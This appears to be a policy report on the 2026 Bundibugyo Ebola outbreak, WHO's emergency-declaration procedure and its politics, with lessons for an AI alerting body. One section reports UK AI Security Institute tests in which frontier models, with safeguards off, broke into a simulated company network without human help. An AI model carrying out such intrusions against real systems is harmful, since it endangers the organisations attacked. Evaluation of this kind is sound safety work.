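In the weeks before the 2026 epidemic was recognised, BEACON, an outbreak-monitoring programme based at Boston University, picked up four reports of illness resembling a viral haemorrhagic fever. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) describes what happened to those reports.

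| Reported | Place | Illness | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | North Kivu, eastern Congo | One suspected Ebola case | Never published |
| 10 March | Kasaï, central Congo | One death, with similar symptoms in several neighbours | Negative for Ebola, by unofficial accounts |
| 30 March | Burundi, near the Congolese border | 35 people ill, five deaths | Negative for Ebola, Marburg and more than 200 other pathogens |
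| 22 April | South Sudan | Three suspected cases | Negative for Ebola, Marburg and two other viruses |

In these cases, investigators went out, the first tests found nothing, and no public explanation followed. Burundi's health ministry went furthest, sending samples to Congo's national laboratory in Kinshasa for sequencing that does not require guessing the pathogen beforehand. Bhadelia and colleagues object that nobody seems to have a duty to keep investigating once the usual tests come back negative. They do not claim that any of the four belonged to the coming epidemic. Kasaï is a long way from the affected provinces, and common diseases often look like Ebola at first.

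The official investigation traced the epidemic to a nurse in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province in north-eastern Congo. Accounts differ on whether the nurse fell ill or died on 24 April. The virus had certainly been spreading before then. Genetic analysis of the first samples pointed to at least a month and a half of transmission, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention dated the first case to around 1 April.

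On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu, a mining area of Ituri. Four health workers there had died within four days, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). Health staff took samples the same day, and the provincial laboratory in Bunia found no Ebola. It used the standard rapid test, which detects the most common kind of Ebola but not the Bundibugyo species. The country had dealt with 16 Ebola outbreaks and had good reason to trust the test.

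Staff then had to get samples to a laboratory in Kinshasa, on the other side of the country. Eight of the first 13 samples contained Bundibugyo virus. The laboratory confirmed the outbreak on 15 May, ten days after the alert, and WHO's Director-General declared a global emergency within two days.

By then Africa's public health agency had counted 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths. Think Global Health (2026), a health policy website, calculated that the outbreak was five times as large as the West African epidemic had been when it was announced in March 2014. That epidemic took about six months to reach a similar size.

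Some critics blame WHO for waiting for the laboratory's confirmation before it told the public. Under Annex 2, an unexplained illness that was killing health workers was reportable even before anyone confirmed its cause. But the report to WHO caused little of the delay, most of which came before 5 May, when no one with the means to identify the virus was looking for it.

Conflict, displacement and miners moving between sites made it harder to collect samples and easier for sick people to leave before anyone examined them. Cuts in foreign aid may also have played a part. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) argues that when the United States cancelled about 80% of its development agency's global health awards, thousands of community health workers who had watched for unusual illness lost their jobs. Think Global Health more cautiously suggests that long-standing gaps in surveillance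 and a shortage of money both contributed. The cuts could explain why a cluster of deaths in March or April did not reach a laboratory, though not why the test in Bunia missed the virus, and nobody has yet measured the resulting delay.

By 2 December 2026, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) had recorded 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in Congo, in 69 health zones across eight provinces. The virus was still spreading in 44 of those zones. In August, when the total was 5,514 cases, ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) already ranked the epidemic second only to West Africa's by confirmed cases.

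Finding patients remains a problem. WHO (2026) reported that 452 of the 720 people who died in the three weeks to mid-November died outside treatment centres, many of them young children. Health workers were following up about 80% of the people exposed to known cases each week, against a target of 95%. Kenya and Nigeria have also had confirmed cases.

### Six days in Uganda

The same virus reached Uganda in early May, and the country contained it. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) measured the response against the 7-1-7 target, which WHO developed with Resolve to Save Lives. The target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the responsible health authority, and seven days to complete early actions such as laboratory confirmation and infection control.

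The first infected traveller crossed from Congo into Uganda on 8 May, went to a private hospital in Kampala on 11 May and died on 14 May. That day a community leader alerted the head of the health service, and the review counts this alert as both detection and notification. Officials appointed an incident commander within three hours of the laboratory's confirmation and completed the last of the early response actions on 16 May. Uganda took six days to detect the outbreak, less than one day to notify the authorities and two days to respond.

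Few outbreaks go that well. Another study of 41 events in five countries found that 54% met the target for detection, 71% for notification and 49% for response. Uganda went on to record 20 cases, 15 of them in people who had caught the virus in Congo. Health workers traced 831 contacts in the first eight weeks, six of whom became infected.

The six-day figure calls for some caution. The count starts when an infected person entered Uganda, so it leaves out the weeks when the virus was spreading undetected in Congo. The patient spent three days in a hospital, but someone outside it raised the alarm. Doctors there had little reason to suspect Ebola, because Bundibugyo patients mostly had fever and stomach symptoms without obvious bleeding. Uganda's officials had also heard informally about suspected cases in Ituri, an advantage their Congolese colleagues could not have had. Kayiwa and colleagues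 acknowledge that the review's participants were largely assessing their own work.

Even so, over nearly twenty years of repeated outbreaks of Ebola and related viruses, Uganda had built emergency operations centres, mobile laboratories and teams ready to travel. Congo had at least as much experience with Ebola, but in Ituri it lacked both a nearby laboratory that could recognise this species and the security health workers needed to move about.

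A timed review of a real event is also better evidence of a country's readiness than a form its ministry fills in each year. Applying Kayiwa's method to Congo, with 1 April as the starting date, would give a detection time of about five weeks.

### Who can examine an advanced AI model?

Governments have far less capacity to detect dangers from AI than from disease. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-equipped exception. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AISI's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body, and AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has studied more than 30 advanced systems.

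AISI's most recent large test shows what this capacity can do. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, became the first to complete an AISI exercise that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder exercises in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted weaknesses. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

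The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards against misuse were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. The results therefore show what the models can do, which a government needs to know, but not what a member of the public could get them to do. Here the government could also use its own evidence to check a company's judgement. OpenAI had rated the cyber abilities of both models as "Critical", and AISI concluded that the results supported the rating.

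Most governments could not have done this. Britain and the ten other countries with similar institutes make up about one in eighteen of the states bound by the IHR, and several of those institutes are much smaller than Britain's. Everyone else has to rely on what developers and AISI choose to publish. Governments need access as well as skill, since only a developer can switch off the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers. Health officials in Bunia lacked the right test but could examine their patients, whereas an AI institute with excellent tests may have no right to examine the model.

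AI tests also go out of date quickly. The network that no model could beat before April was too easy for the best models by December, so AISI would have learned little by running it again. A government that had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have been falsely reassured about the next model, even though its result was accurate. Tests are also narrow. Zero Energy measures whether a model can break into a network, and a model that failed it might still help someone make a pathogen. A negative test for one danger is easily taken as clearance for others, which is how the results in Bunia misled people.

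It is unrealistic to ask nearly 200 governments to build their own AISI. Annex 1 offers a more modest pattern that starts with noticing something unusual. A hospital or a power company could learn to recognise an intrusion that moves faster than human attackers usually do, and to preserve the evidence. A national cybersecurity agency could then send that evidence to a foreign institute, as Burundi sent its samples to Kinshasa. The institute would often also need the developer's records to establish whether an AI system was responsible, and a country with no developers of its own has little means of obtaining them. Governments would have to agree before an incident on access to those records, how fast the institute must reply, and whether the country that asked may publish the answer.

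## Who declares a global health emergency, and what does the declaration do?

Two days after a laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus in May 2026, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The IHR give that decision to the Director-General personally. Governments and outside experts advise, but they cannot make the declaration or veto it.

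### The test and the procedure

An event is a PHEIC only if it is extraordinary, poses a risk to other states through international spread, and may require a coordinated response. The Regulations do not define "extraordinary", which leaves the Director-General considerable discretion.

Few events reach an Emergency Committee. WHO staff first verify a report and make a rapid risk assessment, and only then consider convening a committee (WHO, 2023). WHO can grade an emergency internally and start responding before any declaration.

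Article 12 sets out the formal steps.

1. The Director-General forms a preliminary view that a PHEIC is occurring and consults the affected state.
2. If the state agrees, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee which temporary recommendations would be appropriate.
3. If the two sides have not agreed within 48 hours, the Director-General takes the disagreement to the Committee.
4. After hearing the Committee, the Director-General makes the final decision and sends it to all states, together with the Committee's membership and views.

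Because of the 48-hour limit, a government cannot block a declaration by objecting or staying silent. It can put its case to the Committee, but it cannot postpone the meeting to do so.

The Director-General picks the Committee's members from a standing roster, to which every state may name one expert. The members should include at least one person nominated by the affected state. The Director-General also sets the Committee's agenda and can reject its advice, so critics tend to suspect political pressure when a declaration comes late.

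Article 12 is less clear about whether the Committee must meet first. If the affected state agrees that an emergency exists, the Director-General has to ask the Committee only for advice on recommendations. Yet the article also lists the Committee's advice among the things to consider before deciding, along with the state's information, the Annex 2 questions, the scientific evidence and the risks to health, travel and trade. This ambiguity mattered little in practice before 2026, because every earlier Director-General had convened a committee before declaring an emergency.

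### The pandemic emergency

Since September 2025, a Director-General who declares a PHEIC must also decide whether it is a pandemic emergency. Only a communicable disease can qualify, which rules out a chemical leak or a reactor accident. There must also be wide geographical spread in several states, overstretched health systems, substantial social or economic disruption, and a need for enhanced international action. A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three of these criteria.

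The new pandemic emergency level adds little legal force and serves mainly as a stronger warning. The amended Regulations nearly always mention it in the phrase "including a pandemic emergency", so the same duties apply as in any other PHEIC.

Member states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert," a level below a PHEIC for events that warrant WHO recommendations. WHO can publish what it knows about such an event and offer help, but the Director-General cannot issue a formal alert for it.

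### Nine declarations

| Event | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | August 2010 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force in 2025 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | March 2016 |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | November 2016 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | May 2023 |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | May 2023 |
| Mpox | 14 August 2024 | September 2025 |
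| Ebola (Bundibugyo), Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | In force |

Mpox appears twice because WHO treated the 2024 upsurge as a new event with its own committee. WHO's *Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025) covers that committee's later work. The declarations involve six diseases, all caused by viruses, although the rules have covered chemical and radiological events since 2007.

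Temporary recommendations are supposed to end by the second World Health Assembly after the declaration, but in the unusual case of polio, WHO has kept renewing them for more than a decade.

### The declaration of 17 May 2026

Tedros consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda and made the declaration early on a Sunday. In a press briefing that WHO (2026) published three days later, he said he was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening a committee, and that he did so because urgent action was needed.

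WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) argues each condition in turn. By 16 May, Ituri province had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Those numbers alone might not have been extraordinary, and WHO relied heavily on signs that the outbreak was probably much larger than reported. A high share of the first samples had tested positive, although they came from different places. Clusters of unexplained deaths were appearing across the province. Two travellers from Congo had tested positive in Kampala within a day of each other, with no apparent link between them. WHO also pointed to the deaths of four health workers, the fighting in Ituri and the lack of any approved vaccine or treatment.

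The inference held up. By 20 May there were almost 600 suspected cases.

WHO could easily show international spread because the virus had already reached Uganda. To show that a coordinated response was needed, it offered a single sentence listing tasks such as surveillance and scaling up operations. It did not explain why these tasks required other countries' help, though few people would have disputed that they did. Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein, in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, analysed 101 Emergency Committee statements and found that they had become more detailed and better structured since COVID-19. The researchers still want WHO to adopt a standard interpretation of the three criteria.

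Acting quickly led WHO to make one visible mistake. The first version of its announcement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, but a second test came back negative and WHO corrected the text the same day. The argument for declaring an emergency did not depend on that patient.

The Committee met on 19 May and agreed with Tedros. Its chair, Lucille Blumberg, said afterwards that "our prime aim was to support the decision", according to *WHO*, a Health Policy Watch news report (Anderson, 2026). Experts who meet two days after a public announcement would find it awkward to overturn it, so declaring first is faster but makes them less independent. Declaring first would be even more tempting in an AI incident that unfolded within hours.

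### Why it was not a pandemic emergency

WHO gave no reasons for this part of the decision on 17 May. Tedros came closest to giving one on 20 May, when he rated the risk as high nationally and regionally but low globally. The criterion on geographical spread is the most likely obstacle, because Uganda then had only two cases, both infected in Congo, and had found no transmission between people on its territory.

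The decision was still a matter of judgement, because a high *risk* of wide spread would have met the criterion on spread, and WHO considered Congo's neighbours to be at high risk. But all the criteria must be met, and Uganda's health system was coping.

The criteria do not include the number of deaths. By August the epidemic had killed more than 2,300 people, but the Committee and Tedros again found that it was not a pandemic emergency, as WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports.

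### What WHO recommended

Tedros could declare the emergency without the Committee but needed its views before issuing temporary recommendations. WHO therefore published informal "advice" on 17 May and the formal recommendations on 22 May, in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The recommendations vary by how close a country is to the epidemic.

WHO asked Congo and Uganda to investigate every alert within 24 hours, monitor each patient's contacts for 21 days and report cases to WHO daily. It also asked them to screen departing travellers and keep patients and their contacts from going abroad, except for medical evacuation. WHO suggested negotiating security corridors through the conflict zone, and supplying food, water and money to people whose movements the authorities restricted.

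Neighbouring countries were to treat even one suspected case as a health emergency and arrange access to a laboratory that could identify the virus. Other countries had less to do, mainly informing travellers and preparing hospitals for a feverish patient arriving from the region.

On 17 May WHO wrote that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade, and that such measures "have no basis in science". The formal text, issued within five days, was milder. It says only that WHO did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry "at the time these temporary recommendations are issued".

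### The reviews of August and November

Recommendations lapse after three months, so the Committee has to meet about that often. At its second meeting, on 18 August, Tedros told members that the epidemic had "a big head start", according to Xinhua's *WHO warns DRC Ebola epidemic poses high risk of further spread* (2026). Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026) reported that new confirmed cases were averaging more than 90 a day, well above the rate at the same stage in West Africa. Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July, and the title of the August meeting named only Congo. But a traveller had carried the virus to France, whose representatives also attended. Tedros kept the emergency in force and issued new recommendations on 24 August.

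The Committee met again on 17 November, and Tedros extended the emergency the next day. The revised recommendations, issued a week later, call for faster trials of vaccines and treatments and more intensive work in the parts of Congo where cases are rising. The Committee was also worried about infections inside health facilities, including from unsafe injections, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

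### Law, money and attention

A declaration does not oblige any government to act, and its direct legal effects fall mostly on WHO. The Director-General must issue recommendations, and WHO may share with all states information that the affected country gave it in confidence.

The 2024 amendments added duties on medical supplies. During a PHEIC, WHO must work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines, tests and treatments, and must publish assessments of what countries need and what is available. If a government asks for the technical file on a product and the manufacturer consents, WHO must share it within 30 days so that the national regulator can approve the product sooner. These duties were of little use at first against Bundibugyo virus, because no vaccine or treatment for it had been approved.

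A PHEIC declaration can indirectly change national law. Völkerrechtsblog cites research on COVID-19 showing that governments invoked the PHEIC in executive decrees, and that courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful and proportionate, even though it had no binding force in those countries.

A declaration does not automatically open a fund. The amended Regulations set up a mechanism to help countries find existing money and to seek new contributions, but the mechanism is not a fund. By 20 May 2026 Tedros had released $3.9 million from WHO's contingency fund. The European Union later gave €15 million in humanitarian aid and flew in 100 tonnes of supplies, and Germany pledged about €160 million in broader development aid to Congo and Uganda over two years. Coordinators in the field still reported shortfalls in early July. Some of this aid would probably have come anyway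 as the epidemic grew, so it is a poor measure of the declaration's effect.

The effect on research is a little easier to see. The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat, and the count begins with the declaration, according to IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026), a statement from the mission's secretariat. In May, WHO's research lead expected that doses of one candidate vaccine might be ready for trials in two to three months, and doses of the most promising one in six to nine. By 18 August, two vaccines designed against the virus had entered human trials, and a treatment trial had enrolled 100 patients. That was fast, but on day 100 nothing was licensed for use yet. The Independent Panel's *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026), published that week, called for much faster public health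 work, financing and coordination.

### Do states follow the recommendations?

Researchers have mostly measured compliance at borders, where governments publish their rules. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, searched for the entry rules of all 196 States Parties at the time and found usable information on 187. WHO had advised against general travel bans, but 43 of the 187 (23%) barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, and another 15 (8%) imposed other substantial restrictions, such as quarantine or a medical certificate. In all, 58 states (31%) exceeded or disregarded the advice.

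Fifteen of the 35 countries in WHO's region of the Americas barred entry, as did 18 of the 44 African countries with data, but only one of the 53 in its European region. More than a third of the 43 countries with bans were small island states, which may have doubted that they could manage even one patient. Such doubts cannot explain the bans by Australia and Canada, although Australia insisted that its suspension of visas was not a travel ban.

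Some of the measures could not have worked well. Afghanistan required a certificate showing that the traveller did not have Ebola, but symptoms can take 21 days to appear, and a test may miss the virus until the third day of illness.

The 31% figure comes from data that Rhymer and Speare collected in March and April 2015, months after the declaration, so they would have missed any ban already lifted. For about a third of the countries, they relied on travel websites, news sites or emails. They did not count screening on arrival as a breach, although 85 countries did it and WHO had not recommended it. A country can also exceed WHO's advice without breaking the IHR.

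Compliance was far worse during COVID-19. *The adoption of international travel measures* (Grépin, Song and colleagues, 2024) compiled 11,431 travel measures from the first year of the pandemic. More than 60% of WHO's member states had adopted at least one before the declaration of 30 January 2020, and about half closed their borders completely at some point that year. In the influenza pandemic of 2009 and the West African Ebola epidemic, only 25% to 33% of countries had adopted travel measures. The 60% includes health screening and travel advice as well as bans, so it overstates how many governments had restricted entry by then.

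Grépin and colleagues also cite evidence that the declaration prompted many governments to restrict travel, even though WHO advised against it in the same announcement. Some governments seem to react to the warning that a disease is dangerous and ignore the advice that comes with it. WHO's advice was also open to question, since later research suggests that quarantine combined with testing can be worthwhile if countries adopt it early and widely enough. Grépin and colleagues doubt that most measures in 2020 met that standard.

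In 2026 the same thing happened within days. The United States barred nationals of Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of those countries for 90 days, citing the football World Cup. On 22 May WHO listed only Congo and Uganda as having detected the virus. The United States also arranged to quarantine its own citizens on a Kenyan military base, with no role for Kenya's health authorities, but a Kenyan court suspended the plan.

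Border rules are a small part of what WHO recommends, and much less is known about the rest. In one visible case, the government of Uganda, an affected country, took WHO's costly advice to postpone mass gatherings. By 20 May it had put off its annual Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw two million people. WHO has now asked every state to report quarterly on how it is carrying out the 2026 recommendations, using a standard form.

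## Do politics decide when an emergency is declared?

The Director-General makes the final decision on whether to declare a PHEIC but relies on governments for information, money and access to outbreaks. Critics of WHO argue that this dependence has delayed declarations. The evidence is strongest for the Ebola epidemic of 2014, because WHO's internal messages from that year became public.

### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

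WHO announced the Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014 and declared a PHEIC on 8 August, four and a half months later, by which time nearly 1,000 people had died. Global News' *Emails* describes internal emails and memos that the Associated Press obtained. In mid-April, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office told headquarters that many staff at a leading Guinean hospital had been exposed to the virus, and wrote in capital letters that the office needed support.

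On 4 June, senior staff in Africa suggested declaring an emergency. Sylvie Briand, who ran WHO's department for epidemic diseases, answered the next day that a declaration was "a last resort" and that other diplomatic means might work better for now. On 10 June, a memo warned Margaret Chan, then Director-General, that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. It added that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act". Staff also worried about the affected countries' mining interests and the pilgrimage to Mecca that October.

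A WHO spokeswoman replied that politics had played no role and that reporters had misread the documents, according to CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*. In its talking points, WHO said it had waited because people moved so freely between Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone that it wanted to see whether the virus threatened countries outside that group. It learned in July that the virus did, when a sick passenger from Liberia arrived in Nigeria. This is a weak defence, because the definition of a PHEIC makes no exception for porous borders, and the virus had already spread across three countries.

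The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts appointed by WHO Director-General Margaret Chan at the Executive Board's request, found that politics was one of several causes of the delay in declaring an emergency over Ebola. WHO had worried about challenging governments and harming their trade, and critics had attacked it for declaring an emergency over influenza in 2009. The panel also found that reports from the affected countries were unreliable, that some authorities at first denied having cases, and that earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small, so few people expected this one to grow.

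Chan could also have taken the milder step of convening the Emergency Committee without declaring an emergency. Fidler (2015), in *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations*, points out that a Director-General can do this and that the meeting itself warns other governments. Chan had called such meetings repeatedly for Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a lung disease first reported in 2012. According to the June memo, WHO did not do the same for Ebola because its staff feared that the affected governments would take offence at a meeting as well as at a declaration.

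Nobody knows how many deaths an earlier declaration would have prevented. Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, said that the overall response slowed after the emergency began. The largest deployments, including up to 3,000 American troops, did come after the declaration, but the epidemic was also much bigger by then.

### Ebola in eastern Congo, 2019

Congo announced an Ebola outbreak in its eastern provinces on 1 August 2018. The Emergency Committee advised against a PHEIC in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. By the June meeting WHO had counted 2,108 cases and 1,411 deaths, and the virus had just crossed into Uganda. The committee agreed that the event was extraordinary and that the disease had spread internationally, but it thought formal recommendations would not improve the response.

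Preben Aavitsland, the acting chair, explained this reasoning in WHO's *Emergency Committee press conference* (2019). He said a declaration would let WHO share information without the affected countries' agreement and issue recommendations that states "have to follow". He saw no need for either, since Congo and Uganda were already open with information and countries were already taking WHO's advice. But a declaration might lead airlines to stop flights and neighbours to close their borders, so there was "potentially a lot to lose". Aavitsland overstated the effect of a declaration, because the recommendations are not binding.

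WHO had received only $43.6 million of the $98 million it needed for the response from February to July 2019. A reporter asked why the committee did not declare an emergency to raise the rest, and Aavitsland said this would be a misuse of a declaration.

Tedros declared a PHEIC on 17 July, on the committee's advice, after doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a city of nearly two million people next to Rwanda. PAHO's *Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2019) quotes him as saying it was time "for the world to take notice". That day the committee's chair, Robert Steffen, called the outbreak "still a regional emergency and by no way a global threat", according to Healio's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC a global public health emergency* (2019). A month earlier, Aavitsland had described the outbreak in much the same way as a reason not to declare a PHEIC.

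The committee openly weighed the harm to trade. It had some basis for this, since Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider risks to travel and trade, but those risks are not part of the definition of a PHEIC. The committee had already accepted the first two conditions of that definition, and the third is only that an event *potentially* requires a coordinated international response. WHO, other UN agencies and Congo's neighbours were already mounting such a response.

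### COVID-19 and mpox

For COVID-19, Tedros convened a 15-member committee on 22 January 2020. It did not have enough data from China to decide that day. On 23 January its members were almost equally divided and concluded it was too early for a PHEIC, although they accepted that the virus was spreading between people. They met again on 30 January, after more cases had appeared in other countries, and Tedros declared an emergency.

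Nobody has published internal messages about this decision like those from 2014. The week's delay could reflect deference to China or honest disagreement over limited data, and the committee's statement did not identify who took which side. Jee (2020), a committee member, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that one purpose of the declaration was to warn countries with weak health systems to prepare quickly.

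On 23 July 2022 Tedros declared mpox a PHEIC without the committee's agreement. Mpox was spreading in countries that had never had an outbreak, but few patients were severely ill. The committee had advised against a declaration at its first meeting and could not reach a consensus at its second. Tedros judged that the event met all three criteria. Hemmat and colleagues describe his decision as the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee on a declaration.

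### How committees explain their advice

Researchers have also looked for political influence by checking whether committees apply the three criteria consistently. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) covers the statements from 66 meetings about nine events, from the 2009 influenza pandemic to the first weeks of COVID-19. It records which criteria the committee used in each statement and how the committee explained them.

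Researchers found that emergency committees gave different advice on similar facts. The first Zika committee recommended declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) in 2016 without mentioning international spread or the need for a coordinated response. That same year, another committee said that yellow fever could spread abroad and that countries needed more international support, but advised against a PHEIC. Committees cited how little was known about the virus as a reason to call influenza and Zika extraordinary, but never did so for MERS or COVID-19, though both were new diseases. The polio committee counted the Hajj as a risk for international spread, but the MERS committee did not, although MERS was circulating in the Middle East.

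The 2025 study by Hemmat and colleagues extended the record to 101 statements from ten committees, ending in November 2023. One researcher coded the statements for themes, and the team agreed on the results. The average statement grew from 1,020 words before COVID-19 to 2,992 afterwards. The mpox committee was the first to go through all three criteria and set out its members' disagreements. The study also found that, for Congo in 2019 and again at the fourteenth COVID-19 meeting, committees cited the need to keep the world's attention on the disease. The Regulations do not include that reason.

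Mullen and colleagues concluded that the first influenza statement, only 217 words long, indicated that all three conditions were met, while Hemmat and colleagues found no explicit mention of an extraordinary event in it. Mullen's team also counted criteria that a statement only implied, which may explain the difference.

Inconsistent reasoning does not prove political interference. Each event has its own committee with different members, and a short statement may leave out a careful discussion. Both teams relied on published statements, so neither could know what members said in private. Their results show that outsiders often cannot tell whether politics influenced a decision, which makes suspicion hard to dispel.

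### Where the pressure comes from

The affected government has the most direct influence, because WHO needs its consent to send a team and its help to learn how many people are ill. The panel on Ebola listed "difficult negotiations with countries" among the causes of delay in 2014. Governments press WHO not to declare an emergency on their territory mainly because they expect other countries to restrict travel and trade, as many did after past declarations.

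Donors also influence WHO by restricting how it can spend their money. In 2015, less than 25% of its budget came from members' mandatory dues, and most of the rest was voluntary money restricted to particular purposes. WHO had no core funds for emergency response. The purchasing power of its dues had fallen by a third since 2000 because members had long refused to raise them. Chan asked for a 5% increase in 2015 and did not get it.

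This explains why WHO was weak in the field better than it explains the late declaration. The published messages from 2014 show worries about offending Guinea and its neighbours, which paid WHO very little, but not about offending donors. In 2009 WHO declared an emergency at the influenza committee's first meeting, although some of the first confirmed cases were in the United States, then its largest donor.

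Governments also choose the Director-General. International Health Policies' *IHP News 907* (2026) reports that in November 2026 seven candidates are lobbying the 34 members of WHO's Executive Board, who will reduce the field to three in January 2027. There is speculation about deals between governments that are also negotiating the Pandemic Agreement's annex. Diplomats dismiss this speculation as fiction or say they cannot confirm it.

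A Director-General who wants a second term has a reason not to anger governments. That cannot explain the delay in declaring Ebola an emergency in 2014, because Margaret Chan was already serving her second and final term. Tedros overruled the mpox committee two months after he was re-elected, which fits this explanation better, but one case is weak evidence.

### The case for consulting governments

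There is a serious case for WHO's caution. States face no fine for failing to report an outbreak, so WHO has to keep their trust. If WHO declared an emergency over a health ministry's objections, the ministry might then answer fewer of its questions, and other governments would take note. In 2019 Congo was reporting openly, and a declaration that led other countries to close their borders would have punished it for doing so.

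The events of 2014 weaken this argument, because WHO held back and still received unreliable information. The declaration of May 2026 also showed that consulting a government need not take long. WHO was slow in 2014 because it spent two months worrying about the reaction before it started the formal procedure.

Waiting can also damage trust among other governments. Fidler describes the IHR as a bargain in which countries limit their border measures because they expect affected states and WHO to do their part. Once West African governments and WHO failed to do theirs, other states saw less reason to follow the rules on travel.

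### Would more levels of alert help?

If WHO hesitates to declare a PHEIC because the step is so drastic, a lower level of alert might be easier to use. The panel on Ebola proposed one in 2015, and in January 2020 the divided COVID-19 committee complained of the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice. WHO's members rejected a lower level in the 2024 amendments and added a higher one.

Wenham, Kavanagh and colleagues, in *Problematic Traffic Light Approaches to Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEICs)*, argue against a lower level from the record of similar systems elsewhere:

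- The international scale for hunger has five phases, and in Somalia in 2011 it made the emergency seem normal, so that little happened until the scale reached famine. In Venezuela, missing data kept it from working at all.
- The United States' colour-coded terrorism alert stayed at yellow for its last five years. The government scrapped it because the warnings were too broad for anyone to act on.
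- The UN grades humanitarian crises from one to three, but only the third level has brought a faster response.

They expect that outbreaks would get stuck at amber and that governments would resist a move to red even more strongly. They also object to regional alerts because these could give distant countries a false sense of safety, and those countries often have the money and supplies a response needs.

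These comparisons are useful warnings, but none of the three systems deals with outbreaks. Wenham and colleagues also note that governments paid great attention when Tedros called COVID-19 a "pandemic" in March 2020, though the word then had no legal force. They take this to mean that a PHEIC carries too little weight. It could equally be a reason to add a second, higher level of alert, which the pandemic emergency now provides.

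### Africa's own alert

On 13 August 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared mpox a "public health emergency of continental security". WHO declared its PHEIC the next day. The West African Ebola epidemic had sped up the creation of Africa CDC. The African Union established the agency in 2016 and gave it the power to declare continental emergencies in 2022. Its head, Jean Kaseya, said Africa had to act on mpox without relying on WHO. *From PHEIC to PHECs* argues for the new continental alert partly on the basis of long-standing criticism of how WHO's committees choose their members and reach their decisions.

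An Emergency Committee takes more than a day to assemble, so WHO was probably already preparing its own meeting. The African declaration may still have made it harder for WHO's committee to advise against declaring an emergency.

The legal scholar Roojin Habibi, in an essay introduced by Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?* (2026), considers the African alert a legitimate answer to a system that has often been slow to act on African outbreaks, but doubts that it avoids that system's faults. Africa CDC's statute does not define the emergency, set criteria for it or specify who decides. The agency's 20 advisers wrote their own definition and criteria in 2024, one of which was public concern or fear, and the next group could write different ones. An affected country can lose trade after either an African declaration or a PHEIC, and neither Africa CDC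 nor WHO has the money or staff to deliver vaccines and treatment on its own.

Habibi also warns that two bodies issuing alerts may confuse governments that need to act fast. In this case the confusion was brief, because Africa CDC and WHO's regional office agreed on a single plan and budget the following month.

### Lessons for an AI alerting body

The leading AI developers are in a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China, so the government with most to lose from an AI alert could also be a main funder of the body that issues it. WHO seldom has this problem. Compulsory dues, set by a formula for several years at a time, would make it harder for one government to threaten the budget over one alert. The body's head would also need a reserve to spend without waiting for donors to agree. Developers will probably offer money and staff, and the body should not accept either on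 their terms.

An AI emergency body would need a legal right to see a developer's logs. Without one, it would have to stay on good terms with a company it might be about to name in an alert. Secure funding would not give it that access, just as it would not have given WHO better information in 2014.

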